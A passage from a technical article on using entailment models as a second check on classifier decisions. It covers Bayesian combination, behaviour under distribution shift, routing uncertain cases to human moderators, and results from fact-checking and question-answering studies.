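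This dependence is a problem when the classifier is overconfident, which is the situation the check is meant to help with. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) used Bayes' rule to combine image classifiers' probabilities with human labels. When they rescaled a classifier's probabilities to make it more overconfident without changing its decisions, the combined error rate moved towards the classifier's own, because the human label could no longer outweigh the classifier. They therefore calibrate the classifier with temperature scaling before combining. In one of their tests, the classifier was wrong on 6.1% of images, people were wrong on 4.6%, and the combination was wrong on 2.9%.

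Their method also handles more than two possible verdicts, so neutral verdicts and contradictions can have different weights. As an invented example, split the earlier rates as follows:

| Verdict | Share of right decisions | Share of wrong decisions | A confidence of 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 82.5% | 21.5% | 0.97 |
| Neutral | 14.5% | 28.5% | 0.82 |
| Contradiction | 3% | 50% | 0.35 |

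A single flag would assign 0.67 to both lower rows, too little for a neutral verdict and far too much for a contradiction.

Bayes' rule is closely related to the learned rule. In log-odds form, it adds the logarithm of the verdict's likelihood ratio to the classifier's log-odds, so each possible verdict has a fixed weight. This assumes that the classifier and the check err independently, which would make the check as likely to flag a confident mistake as a hesitant one.

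### The same weights after a shift

Now suppose the posts change and the entailment model becomes less accurate, so that the check flags only 60% of wrong decisions and flags 35% of right ones. Suppose also, for now, that the classifier stays calibrated, so 90% of its decisions at 0.90 are still right. A flag should now multiply the odds that a decision is right by 0.35 / 0.60, or about 0.58, which lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.84. A pass should raise it to 0.94.

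| Setting and verdict | Right | Wrong | Actual share right | Result with the old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, flag | 1,575 | 785 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Familiar, pass | 7,425 | 215 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Shifted, flag | 3,150 | 600 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Shifted, pass | 5,850 | 400 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A system that keeps the old weights overcorrects in both directions. It lowers the probability of flagged decisions by 23 points when 6 would be right, and raises the probability of passed ones by 7 points when 4 would be right.

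A shift usually damages the classifier's calibration too. If only 70% of the decisions it assigns a probability of 0.90 are now right, the correct probabilities are 0.58 after a flag and 0.79 after a pass, but the old weights still give 0.67 and 0.97. They overstate both the classifier's accuracy and the reliability of the verdict. These errors partly cancel after a flag but add up after a pass, when one decision in five is wrong and the old weights predict one in thirty-five. In this example a pass is therefore more misleading than a flag, although flags get more attention.

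### Routing to abstention or a person

A combined probability still needs a rule for action. If a moderator's review always finds the right label, a review is worth its cost when

(1 − combined probability) × cost of a wrong label > cost of a review

If a wrong label costs five times as much as a review, the system should accept decisions with a probability of being correct above 0.80 and send the rest to moderators. In the familiar setting, moderators would review the 2,360 flagged decisions and catch 785 errors. In the shifted setting with a calibrated classifier, the old weights would send moderators 3,750 decisions containing 600 errors. Those errors would have cost as much as 3,000 reviews, so reviewing all 3,750 decisions costs more than it saves. The same reviews would be worthwhile if a wrong label cost ten times as much as a review.

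Saeed and colleagues choose their threshold using labelled calibration data. They try thresholds from strict to permissive, and for each one they compute an upper limit, at 90% confidence, on the error rate among accepted decisions. They stop when that limit exceeds a target such as 10%, and keep the last threshold that passed. This guarantees, with 90% probability, that the error rate meets the target, but only on data like the calibration data.

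They then tested the thresholds on shifted data, where the guarantee doesn't apply. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with their learned score, and in 5 to 15 with the model's plain confidence and the same procedure. The better score helped, but carefully setting thresholds on data from a different distribution did not prevent violations.

A system can also route whole groups of inputs. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* proposes sending text from severely shifted domains straight to people and using confidence thresholds only for the rest, but doesn't test this. Saeed and colleagues tested a milder version, which applied a stricter threshold to inputs that looked unfamiliar or arrived after a drift alarm, and it changed little.

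### R2VC

R2VC is a fact-checking system that uses several of these rules at once. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, have a language model write 16 candidate verdicts on a claim, each based on a random selection from the same retrieved Wikipedia passages. An entailment model compares the claim with each passage, and a formula with hand-set weights scores the candidate:

score = 0.6 · entailment + 0.2 · coverage − 0.3 · max(0, contradiction − entailment) + 0.1 · label agreement + 0.1 · citation match − 0.1 · (1 − citation validity)

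- **Entailment and contradiction** are the highest such scores for any passage.
- **Coverage** is the average of the six highest entailment scores.
- **Label agreement** is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how well the candidate's verdict matches the one implied by the entailment scores.
- **Citation match** measures whether the candidate cites the passages that best entail the claim.
- **Citation validity** measures the overlap in words and numbers between the claim and a passage.

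The formula puts little weight on contradiction. For the five mpox passages, with no label agreement and the maximum citation score, the combined score is about 0.57. That is just above R2VC's threshold of 0.55, so the wrong decision would pass this step.

The formula also gives a higher score for entailment whatever verdict the candidate gives. Taken literally, it would give a very low score to a correct verdict of "False" based on a clear contradiction. R2VC's good results on refuted claims suggest that the software swaps the two scores in such cases.

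Dixit and Pandey feed this score into a logistic regression rather than treating it as a probability. The regression also uses the language model's own token probabilities, the share of candidates that agree, and other features. They fitted this calibration step on 10,000 labelled examples from VitaminC, a dataset in which small edits to Wikipedia sentences change whether they support a claim. R2VC picks the candidate with the highest calibrated confidence. It answers "Uncertain" if that confidence is below 0.60 or the hand-weighted score is below 0.55.

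On FEVER, a large set of claims to check against Wikipedia, R2VC raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 74.5% to 84.7%. How much of this comes from the entailment model is less clear. In the main ablation, which removes one component at a time, accuracy fell to 76.2% without entailment-based selection. But that row matches, on every measure, the results for a system that also lacks the calibration step, so the entailment model can't get credit for the whole drop. A separate comparison is more useful, because it changes only how the system chooses among the 16 candidates:

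| Choice among candidates | FEVER accuracy | VitaminC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest generation probability | 75.9% | 87.0% |
| Majority vote | 78.1% | 90.5% |
| Entailment-based score | 80.3% | 96.3% |
| Full R2VC, with calibration and abstention | 84.7% | 97.5% |

Entailment-based selection beat a majority vote by 2.2 points on FEVER and by 5.8 points on VitaminC, which the language model had also been trained on. Calibration and abstention then added 4.4 points on FEVER. Abstention can raise accuracy here because "Uncertain" counts as correct when a claim's label is "not enough information". On a task without that label, abstention would lower coverage instead.

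Calibration also made the stated confidence more trustworthy. Without it, the Brier score on FEVER (the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome) rose from 0.083 to 0.161. But calibration couldn't correct for bad evidence. Dixit and Pandey examined 250 errors by hand and found that failed searches were the most common cause and produced the most overconfident mistakes.

### DAVinCI

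DAVinCI, described in *Trust but Verify* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler rule. It gives an entailment model a claim and its evidence, and keeps the verdict only if the model's confidence is at least 0.6. Otherwise it changes the answer to "not enough information". Because DAVinCI has no separate classifier probability to combine with the verdict, its rule is a fallback for when the entailment model is uncertain and doesn't settle conflicts between that model and a classifier.

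They tested four entailment models with and without DAVinCI. On FEVER, DAVinCI raised accuracy by 1 to 8 points, and the best result was 48%. On CLIMATE-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, it raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points, to between 60% and 66%.

In CLIMATE-FEVER, 996 of the 1,535 claims are labelled "not enough information", so a system that always gave that answer would be 65% accurate. Even with DAVinCI, three of the four models were less accurate than this, and the fourth was about one point better. Changing doubtful verdicts to the most common label can raise accuracy without improving how well the system judges evidence.

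The threshold tests show the same effect. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered all four models' accuracy by up to 11 points on FEVER, where only 30% of claims have that label. On CLIMATE-FEVER, accuracy stayed level or rose by up to 3 points. A threshold tuned on one of these datasets would work poorly on the other. Rawte and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-tuned thresholds may not carry over to new domains.

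The ablations vary the threshold and the evidence but never remove the entailment model, so they can't measure its contribution. They do suggest that the evidence it receives matters, since accuracy on FEVER was 4 to 18 points higher with the full evidence than with short extracts.

### What the labelled data has to match

The odds calculation depends on the classifier's calibration and on the rates at which the check flags right and wrong decisions. A shift can change any of these separately. In the worked example, the check's rates changed. A new mix of labels can also change them, even if the entailment model works as well as before on each label. Suppose the check flags 90% of wrong "accurate" decisions but only 50% of wrong "misleading" ones. If the two kinds of error are equally common, it flags 70% of all errors. If four-fifths of the errors are wrong "misleading" decisions, it flags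 58%. Measuring the rates separately for each label keeps the mix from affecting them.

Per-label adjustments are similarly fragile. Li, Li and Wan raised their benchmark score from 79.4 to 81.3 by multiplying each label's probability by its own constant, 1.40 for "Supported" and 0.65 for "Topical Match". They warn that the constants suit the label mix they observed and may need re-estimating after a shift.

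A small labelled sample from the new setting can help a lot if the combining rule has few parameters. Kerrigan and colleagues needed only ten labelled images for their combined predictions to beat both the classifier and the people. They started by assuming, reasonably, that people are mostly right and classifiers are usually overconfident, then used the labels to adjust those assumptions. However, the labelled images resembled the test images, and the experiments didn't include text.

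Ten random posts are too few to estimate an entailment check's detection rate, because the classifier would get perhaps one of them wrong. Even 100 posts would contain only about ten errors if the classifier is 90% accurate, and a detection rate of 78.5% measured on ten errors has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Moderators' reviews provide more labels, but moderators who see only flagged posts never find the errors that the check passed. They also need to review a random sample of passed decisions.

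### What a system can do without labels

Some changes can be detected without labelled data. Saeed and colleagues use a chi-squared test to compare how often each label appears in the last 50 decisions with its usual frequency. The test caught 95% to 99% of shifts in the label mix that detectors based on confidence or on the text itself had missed. Such an alarm is a reason to doubt the old weights, but it doesn't supply new ones.

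The share of decisions that the check flags is also visible, but it is easy to misread. In the worked example, it rises from 23.6% to 37.5% after the shift. If the check's detection and false alarm rates had stayed the same, this would mean that 33% of the classifier's decisions were wrong. The actual share is still 10%, and the flag rate rose because the check's own rates changed. The flag rate alone can't distinguish an increase in classifier errors from a change in the check's rates.

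With at least three signals, it is sometimes possible to estimate error rates from how often the signals agree. Suppose that each gives a yes-or-no judgement of whether a decision is right, and that their errors are independent. The covariance between signals 1 and 2 is then u₁ · u₂, where each u depends on how accurate that signal is and how common right decisions are. Three pairs of signals give three such equations, so

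u₁² = cov₁₂ · cov₁₃ / cov₂₃

A classifier and one entailment model give only one equation for two unknowns, the entailment model's accuracy and the share of the classifier's decisions that are right. To separate the two, a system would need a third signal, such as another entailment model trained on different data, and a further statistic based on all three signals.

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to models that judge answers to exam-style questions. The judges' errors are not independent, and an older method that assumed they were did worse than a plain average in seven of ten settings. FUSE first chooses score cut-offs that make the judges' signals look as independent as possible, then estimates their accuracy. On a mixture of five question sets, it picked a correct answer more often than a plain average did. A method that learned its weights from labels for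 5% of the questions did worse than the plain average, whether the labels came from all five sets or just one.

Kerrigan and colleagues also have a version that needs no correct labels. It alternates between guessing the labels and re-estimating the error rates. It works with two signals because it assumes that the classifier's rescaled probabilities are still a fair guide to the correct labels. If a health classifier consistently mislabels posts about skin contact, this method could attribute the classifier's mistakes to the entailment model.

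When none of this is possible, a system can try a range of plausible error rates and check whether the action changes. For a flagged decision with a confidence of 0.90, the two sets of rates in the worked example give 0.67 and 0.84. The missing labels therefore affect the action only if the threshold for accepting a decision lies between those two values. With a threshold of 0.90, the system should send the decision to a moderator under both sets of rates, and with a threshold of 0.60 it should accept the decision under both.

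## What experiments have found

In 2021, Chen and colleagues ran the closest direct test of an entailment check under distribution shift, using it on a question-answering model. Such a model picks a few words from a passage as its answer and gives them a probability, much as a classifier does with a label. Most later experiments measured whether entailment scores improve benchmark accuracy, and their results range from a useful gain to a clear loss.

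### The 2021 test

Chen and colleagues trained their model on Natural Questions, which contains questions from real users. They applied it without further training to trivia questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ), a dataset that includes unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0) and a dataset designed to mislead models (adversarial SQuAD). They ranked the answers with the logistic rule described earlier, which they had tuned only on Natural Questions.

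F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. On the 20% of questions where the system was most confident, F1 was 81.6 using the model's own probability and 87.1 using the combination, which removes about 30% of the shortfall from a perfect score. These figures are averages over five datasets, including Natural Questions itself, so they mix familiar and unfamiliar data. However, the combination beat the model's own probability on every dataset, so the gain didn't come only from the familiar one.

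To train the entailment model behind this result, Chen and colleagues ran the Natural Questions training set through their pipeline, which produced about 191,000 pairs of premise and hypothesis. They labelled a pair "entailed" if the question-answering model's answer was right and "not entailed" if it was wrong. Their best entailment model was trained on these pairs and an equal number from MNLI, a standard entailment dataset.

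These labels record whether an answer was right, which isn't quite the same as whether the sentence supported it. They also come from the mistakes of the model that the check was meant to supervise, so the entailment model may have learned that model's typical errors as well as entailment. This is a reasonable way to build a check, but it makes the check less independent of the supervised model than the design suggests.

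Used alone, entailment models trained only on MNLI or on FEVER, the Wikipedia fact-checking dataset, ranked answers poorly on average. Models trained on the converted questions did about as well as the question-answering model's own probability, and only combining the two did clearly better. On both SQuAD datasets, however, the off-the-shelf MNLI model ranked answers better than the question-answering model's probability did. Those datasets contain many passages that nearly match the question but differ in some detail, and entailment models learn to detect such mismatches.

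### What the conversion contributes

The pipeline uses fine-tuned language models to convert the question and answer into a statement and to rewrite the sentence containing the answer so that it stands alone. For "Who plays the bad guy in the Good Place?" and the answer "Ted Danson", the statement is "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place", and the rewritten sentence includes the name of the series. The entailment model rejected this answer. Danson is the right answer, but the sentence says only that he plays Michael, not that Michael is the bad guy.

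Chen and colleagues then tested the off-the-shelf entailment model with parts of the pipeline removed. They tried attaching the answer to the question without converting it, using the sentence without rewriting it, and giving the model the whole passage. On average, converting the question and rewriting the sentence both helped. On Natural Questions and BioASQ, though, the whole passage worked better than the rewritten sentence, probably because some of the necessary information was elsewhere in the passage.

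The researchers also trained an entailment model on whole passages instead of rewritten sentences. Combined with the question-answering model, it did much worse than their best system, mainly on the two SQuAD datasets. The comparison somewhat favors the best system, because about 95% of the 86,000 examples used to train its question converter came from SQuAD. The converter might work less well on questions in an unfamiliar style.

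A health classifier wouldn't need the converter, because its claim can come from a template. It would still need the rewriting step, and given the mixed results, it's probably worth keeping the full passage as a fallback.

### Answers that the text doesn't support

Chen and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf entailment model that had not been trained on SQuAD data. They used SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the accompanying passage can't answer. The question-answering model answers these questions anyway, always wrongly, and the entailment model rejected 78.5% of its answers. For the answerable questions, they gave the entailment model the reference answers, and it accepted 82.5%. Its accuracy on held-out examples from its own dataset was 90.2%.

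The earlier calculation of odds used these two figures as the detection rate and the false alarm rate, but both are narrower than that. The 78.5% covers only one kind of mistake, answering when the passage has no answer. It doesn't show how often the check would catch a wrong name picked from a passage that also contains the right one. The 17.5% is the share of correct reference answers, written by people, that the check rejected. The rate could differ for a model's own correct answers.

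Still, the check seems to detect something here that confidence misses. Kamath and colleagues tried to identify unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 with a confidence threshold and with a calibrator, a small model that predicts whether an answer is right. The threshold gave the right response to 53.1% of questions and the calibrator to 54.0%, against 48.9% for a system that always gave the most common response. Their measure also requires correct answers to the answerable questions, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 78.5% and 82.5%.

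Kamath and colleagues conclude that spotting unanswerable questions is a very different task from knowing when to abstain under shift, since an unanswerable question can look just like the training data. Good results on SQuAD 2.0 therefore show that a check can find unsupported answers, which is useful, but not that it works under shift.

### Whether another second signal would do as well

Combining almost any two imperfect signals can help, so the gain from 81.6 to 87.1 may not come entirely from using an entailment model. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a second, identical question-answering model and combined it with the first by the same rule. They plot the results but don't report the numbers, so it's hard to say exactly how much of the 5.5-point gain depends on the second model being an entailment model.

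The 2021 test also included the calibrator from Kamath and colleagues, a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Its seven inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. The calibrator did about as well as the question-answering model's own probability and clearly worse than the entailment check.

That comparison probably understates what a calibrator can do. Chen and colleagues trained theirs only on Natural Questions, whereas Kamath and colleagues got their best results by adding examples from a third dataset, different from both the training data and the unfamiliar test data. Chen and colleagues also scored each dataset separately and averaged the results, while Kamath and colleagues tested on an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues found that their calibrator's advantage almost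 disappeared when the questions were all of one kind. The calibrator helps mainly by correcting the model's excess confidence on unfamiliar questions relative to familiar ones, and that imbalance does not arise in a test with only one kind of question.

A health classifier in the first weeks of an mpox outbreak would receive a mixture of posts about old and new topics. On mixed questions, Kamath and colleagues measured how many each method could answer at a given accuracy:

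| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Own confidence, after also training the model on the third dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on familiar data only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on familiar data and a third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Confidence averaged over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
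| Calibrator with a third dataset and dropout | 60.0% | 35.0% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network on each run, so the fifth method needs no second model and no labels from a new domain. It needs 30 runs per question, but an entailment check that scores a claim against dozens of passages may not take less compute. A new test of an entailment check should include these methods, ideally on the same mixture.

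A second model can also help identify wrong answers without judging entailment. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second language model to measure how improbable the first model's answer is. For exam questions answered by the small model Gemma-270M, this signal had an AUROC of 0.828 when the second model was Qwen-7B, but only 0.566 when it was the much smaller Qwen-0.5B. The signal's usefulness depends heavily on the choice of second model, and there is no reason to expect entailment models to be different. The experiment measured how well the signal distinguished right answers from wrong ones and didn't test for distribution shift.

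An entailment check would look better than it is if it were compared with a generative model's average probability for its whole output. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* reports that this average stayed above 0.9 on tweets even when the output was wrong. Most of the output was fixed formatting, which the model could predict easily whatever the input. The probability of the extracted names alone had an AUROC of 0.721 under severe shift.

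### The errors of the 2021 check

Chen and colleagues examined 300 errors by hand, taking 100 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD 2.0. In 220 cases the check had rejected a right answer, and in 80 it had accepted a wrong one. Adding up their counts for the three datasets gives this breakdown:

| Cause | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model misjudged the pair | 109 | 26 |
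| Passage didn't support the answer | 67 | 0 |
| Necessary information was elsewhere in the passage | 31 | 0 |
| Conversion or rewriting failed | 13 | 5 |
| Answer was acceptable but differed from the reference | 0 | 23 |
| Reference answers were wrong or incomplete | 0 | 26 |

The 67 cases in the second row are only formally errors. One question asked who developed the central processing unit, and the reference answer was John von Neumann. The premise said only that he had distributed a report about a computer called EDVAC. Chen and colleagues argue that rejecting the answer was better, since the text gave no reason to believe it. Similarly, in the last two rows, the reference answer or strict matching was at fault for 49 of the 80 accepted answers that were marked wrong. Altogether, the check's decision was defensible in 116 of the 300 cases. The entailment model was clearly mistaken in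 135, and the conversion steps caused only 18.

The source of the passages made a large difference. Right answers that the passage did not support made up 42 of the 100 TriviaQA errors but only 2 of the 100 SQuAD 2.0 errors. The TriviaQA passages came from a search, whereas people wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at the passage. Evidence for health posts also comes from a search, so the TriviaQA figure is more relevant to them.

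These counts come from a sample of errors, with no record of how many decisions the check got right, so they don't give an error rate.

### Requiring the two models to agree

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* reports a much less encouraging result for a simple veto. The study used 2,035 claims from the datasets SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts, and CliniFact, which covers clinical research. Three small language models labelled each claim "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence" after reading five retrieved sentences. An off-the-shelf entailment model scored the same sentences one by one. The system kept a verdict only if the language model and the entailment model both gave it, and otherwise returned "Not Enough Evidence".

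| Language model | Macro-F1 alone | Macro-F1 with the agreement rule | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.739 | 11 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.720 | 0.673 | 29 | 145 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.639 | 0.599 | 77 | 178 |

The entailment model had a macro-F1 of just 0.316, so the rule allowed a far weaker model to block Qwen3's labels. The reported shares imply that Qwen3 assigned a definite label, "Support" or "Contradict", to about 735 claims, and that about 90% of those labels were right. The entailment model's output differed from about 161 of them, and Qwen3's label was right in 133 of those cases, or 83%. When the two models did not disagree, about 92% of Qwen3's definite labels were right.

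The check flagged about 38% of Qwen3's wrong definite verdicts and 20% of its right ones, so a disagreement carried some information. It should have lowered confidence in a definite verdict from 90% to 83%, which is not nearly enough to overturn it. A system that updated the odds with those rates would have kept nearly all the verdicts that the agreement rule threw away.

Agreement with the entailment model was a better sign of a correct verdict for some models than for others. Across all three labels, Qwen3's verdicts were right 91.2% of the time when the entailment model agreed, compared with 80.8% overall. For Mistral the figures were 78.1% and 77.2%, so its verdicts were barely more accurate when the two models agreed. Even always choosing the correct verdict when either model had it would have raised Qwen3's macro-F1 only to 0.834, though Mistral's would have reached 0.783.

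Much of the entailment model's weakness came from the system's rule for combining its scores, which ignored neutral scores. The model got 978 of the 1,025 "Not Enough Evidence" claims wrong, but in 61.5% of those cases more than 90% of its weighted score was neutral. A rule that used the neutral score might have done considerably better.

The entailment model was 74.3% accurate on SciFact and 27.0% accurate on CliniFact. The study acknowledges that this gap can't be attributed to shift alone, because the datasets also differed in their labels. Every "Contradict" claim came from SciFact and every "Not Enough Evidence" claim came from CliniFact.

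The same imbalance makes the agreement rule look worse. No SciFact claim in the test had the label "Not Enough Evidence", so the rule could never correct a verdict on SciFact, and it lowered accuracy there by 17 to 19 points. But it also lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points on CliniFact, where that label was the most common. A balanced test would probably show a smaller loss, but there is no sign that it would show a gain.

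### Abstaining on the strength of entailment scores

A less drastic use of the same scores is to decide when to abstain. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the system described earlier, which splits a claim into conditions and checks each one, on SciFact and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe. They used six language models but kept the same off-the-shelf entailment model and thresholds throughout. They report that abstaining substantially reduces error at moderate coverage.

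On PubMedQA, the reported figures support a weaker conclusion. When the system abstained on the 20% of questions with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest was higher than with no abstention for all six language models, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. With GPT-4o mini, for example, it rose from 51.5% to 56.0%. Averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of questions answered), the error rate was lower than at full coverage, so a small group of the most confident answers was more often right, even though the scores didn't identify the worst fifth.

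The SciFact results look better, but they come from an unusual test in which every claim must have had the label "not enough information". When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the entailment step, the system gave that answer by default every time and was 100% accurate. Its macro-F1 was 0.333, the score for perfect accuracy when only one of three labels occurs. With the entailment step on, the error rate fell from about 60% to 51% when the system abstained on a fifth of the claims.

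The paper describes this result as degenerate and uses it only as a diagnostic. The result also changes the meaning of the main result, because the full system's 60% error rate was the share of claims on which it found support or contradiction where the dataset recorded neither. That is a high rate of false verdicts for a check meant to detect missing evidence.

Splitting the claims may have been part of the problem. Without splitting, accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 35.0% to 55.0% with GPT-5.2 and from 37.5% to 55.0% with Mistral Large. Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute the lower risk in this version to earlier abstention, but abstention can't explain a rise in accuracy at full coverage. Dey and Collomosse also found that splitting short claims lowered accuracy.

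This system's confidence comes only from the entailment scores, so the experiment can't show what they would add to a classifier's own probability. *HALT-RAG* (2025) describes a system that detects unsupported statements in generated text and learns more of the decision from labelled data. It trains a calibrated classifier on the outputs of two entailment models and simple features of the wording. On the HaluEval benchmark, abstaining on about 10% of cases substantially improved its precision, the share of its detections that were right.

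### Entailment scores as an extra component

An entailment check can also have almost no effect. *Shrome at Touché* (Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar, 2026) describes a system that marks the words in a news sentence that express a cause or an effect. As a final step, the system checked each marking with an off-the-shelf entailment model. The premise was the news sentence, and the hypothesis was a statement that the sentence describes a causal event involving the marked words. The system dropped any marking with an entailment probability below 0.1.

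On 340 development sentences containing 473 correct markings, the check removed three markings. The F1 score for exact matches rose from 0.5933 to 0.5953, while a score that gives credit for partial overlap fell from 0.7800 to 0.7781. Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar call the change within noise and ran no significance test. The effect was probably small because the threshold was very low and the hypothesis was true of almost any marking, since almost any words taken from a causal sentence are "involved" in a causal event.

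A simpler cross-check within the same system helped more. A separate classifier decided whether each sentence was causal, and the system overturned a "causal" decision if the marking model marked nothing. This corrected 31 errors and introduced 15, raising F1 from 0.869 to 0.895. However, the rule was chosen from ten candidates using the same 340 sentences. The system scored 0.869 on the held-out test set, but the classifier wasn't tested there without the rule, so it's unclear how much of the gain survived. Neither result is strong evidence about entailment under shift, but together they suggest that a second check needs to address a question whose answer could plausibly differ from the first.

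In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) compared two ways of using an entailment model for SciHal, a competition to decide whether the cited abstracts support a claim in an AI-generated answer, contradict it or leave it unverifiable. Their best method fine-tuned an entailment model directly on the competition's training data. It came fourth, with an F1 of 0.58 weighted by label frequency.

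The same study also gave a second classifier an off-the-shelf entailment model's probabilities and a measure of similarity between the claim and the abstracts. This classifier scored 0.34. Fine-tuning the similarity model raised the score to 0.51, which was still lower than the score from direct fine-tuning. A language model with a few examples in its prompt scored 0.45.

This matches the 2021 test, in which entailment models trained on converted questions beat those trained only on standard datasets. When labels for the task exist, training the entailment model on them seems better than adding a learned rule on top of unchanged scores. However, Galimzianova and colleagues had about 3,600 labelled claims, and a moderator with that many labels for a new outbreak could retrain the classifier instead.

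### Which experiments measured shift

Only two of the experiments above, those by Chen and colleagues and by Kamath and colleagues, train a decision-making model on one dataset and measure how well a method catches its mistakes on others. Of these, only the test by Chen and colleagues includes an entailment model. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* also compares familiar with unfamiliar text but has no entailment check.

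The agreement study and the abstention study apply off-the-shelf entailment models to scientific text, which probably differs from the models' training data. Neither study includes a matching test on text similar to that training data, so they measure accuracy in a difficult domain but not how much the shift changes it. The causality system and the SciHal entry draw their training and test data from the same collections. The tests of R2VC and DAVinCI, the two fact-checking systems described earlier, also mainly measure accuracy.

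A drop in score from one dataset to another isn't enough to show distribution shift. In SciHal, the fine-tuned entailment model scored 0.75 on held-out training data but 0.58 on the competition's leaderboard, although both datasets came from the same source. The organisers had used a stricter labelling process for the test set and part of the training data, which made those examples harder. The causality system's exact-match F1 fell by 12 points from the development set to the test set. Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar think the most likely cause is overfitting to the development set and say they have no evidence of a specific shift.

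The datasets in the 2021 test differ from Natural Questions in topic, style and whether the questions have answers. Because all three changed at once, the test can show that an entailment check still helped on average, but not which changes it helped with. It is also a single study of models that are now five years old, and a modern classifier may make different mistakes.

### Scoring the check as a shift detector

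All these experiments score a check against whether the classifier's decisions were right. A study could instead measure how well the check's scores separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tests this task, called out-of-distribution detection, separately from error prediction.

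A limited search found no study that scores an entailment check in this way. The closest study, *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020), describes a model that works out what a user wants by comparing each request with labelled examples. The model was first trained on entailment. It also detects requests outside the list of known intents, and it performed well on a large dataset containing such requests. But this model is itself the classifier, so the result doesn't show what a separate entailment check would detect.

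A good shift detector may not be a good error detector. Kamath and colleagues retrained their calibrator, with the same inputs and data, to predict whether a question was familiar instead of whether the answer was right. When they used it to decide when to abstain, the system could answer only 37.9% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48.2% when they used the model's own confidence. The retrained calibrator did worse because the model gets many unfamiliar questions right.

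The earlier worked example gives an idea of how an entailment check might score. There, the check flagged 23.6% of decisions before the shift and 37.5% after it. If one picks a familiar and an unfamiliar post at random and uses the flag to guess which is which, the AUROC is

0.5 + (0.375 − 0.236) / 2 ≈ 0.57

For recognising a single unfamiliar post, this is barely better than guessing. Over 1,000 posts, however, the number of flags would rise from about 236 to 375, far more than chance alone would explain. The check could therefore still show clearly that the stream as a whole had changed.

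## What a disagreement shows

A system can treat a disagreement as a sign that one decision is wrong or as a sign that the data have shifted. The argument for treating it as a sign of shift runs as follows:

1. The evidence bears on the decision.
2. The entailment model stays more accurate than the classifier on the new data.
3. The two models don't fail on the same inputs.
4. So when the data shift and the classifier makes more mistakes, disagreements become more frequent.

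A formula for the flag rate, the share of all decisions that the check flags, makes the argument easier to test. If π is the share of decisions that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

flag rate = π · d + (1 − π) · f = f + π · (d − f)

More mistakes produce more flags as long as d is larger than f and both rates stay the same. The premises matter because they affect d and f.

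### The premises

If the retrieved text is irrelevant to the decision, the correct verdict is neutral whether the decision is right or wrong. So if a search finds nothing useful for 30% of mpox posts, a perfect check that flags neutral verdicts will flag at least 30% of decisions, however good the classifier is. Counting contradictions separately from neutral verdicts avoids most of this problem.

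The premise about accuracy helps decide which model to blame. Suppose there are only two labels, the entailment model always favours one of them, and the two models err independently. A disagreement then means that exactly one model is wrong. If the classifier is wrong on a share a of inputs and the entailment model on a share b, the odds that the classifier is at fault are

a(1 − b) / b(1 − a)

These odds are above 1 only if a is larger than b. But a less accurate entailment model can still provide some information, as the agreement study with Qwen3 showed.

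The argument for detecting shift depends on d and f staying roughly constant, which is a stronger requirement than the entailment model being more accurate than the classifier. Suppose a shift lowers the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 60% and the entailment model's from 90% to 80%. The entailment model is still more accurate, but it now errs twice as often, and its mistakes account for some of the extra flags.

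Joint failures lower the detection rate, because the check passes any mistake that it shares with the classifier. In the extreme case, a second signal that adds nothing about correctness to the classifier's own output can't improve error detection, as Kalita and Singh prove. For less extreme cases, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula. Suppose two models judge the same false claims and wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

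p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the classifier calls 40% of false mpox posts accurate and the entailment model would find support for 21.5% of them. If the two models' errors are independent, the check misses 21.5% of the classifier's mistakes. It misses 34% if the errors have a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues report for the written answers of pairs of language models. They didn't test a classifier paired with an entailment model, so the correlation for that pair could be higher or lower.

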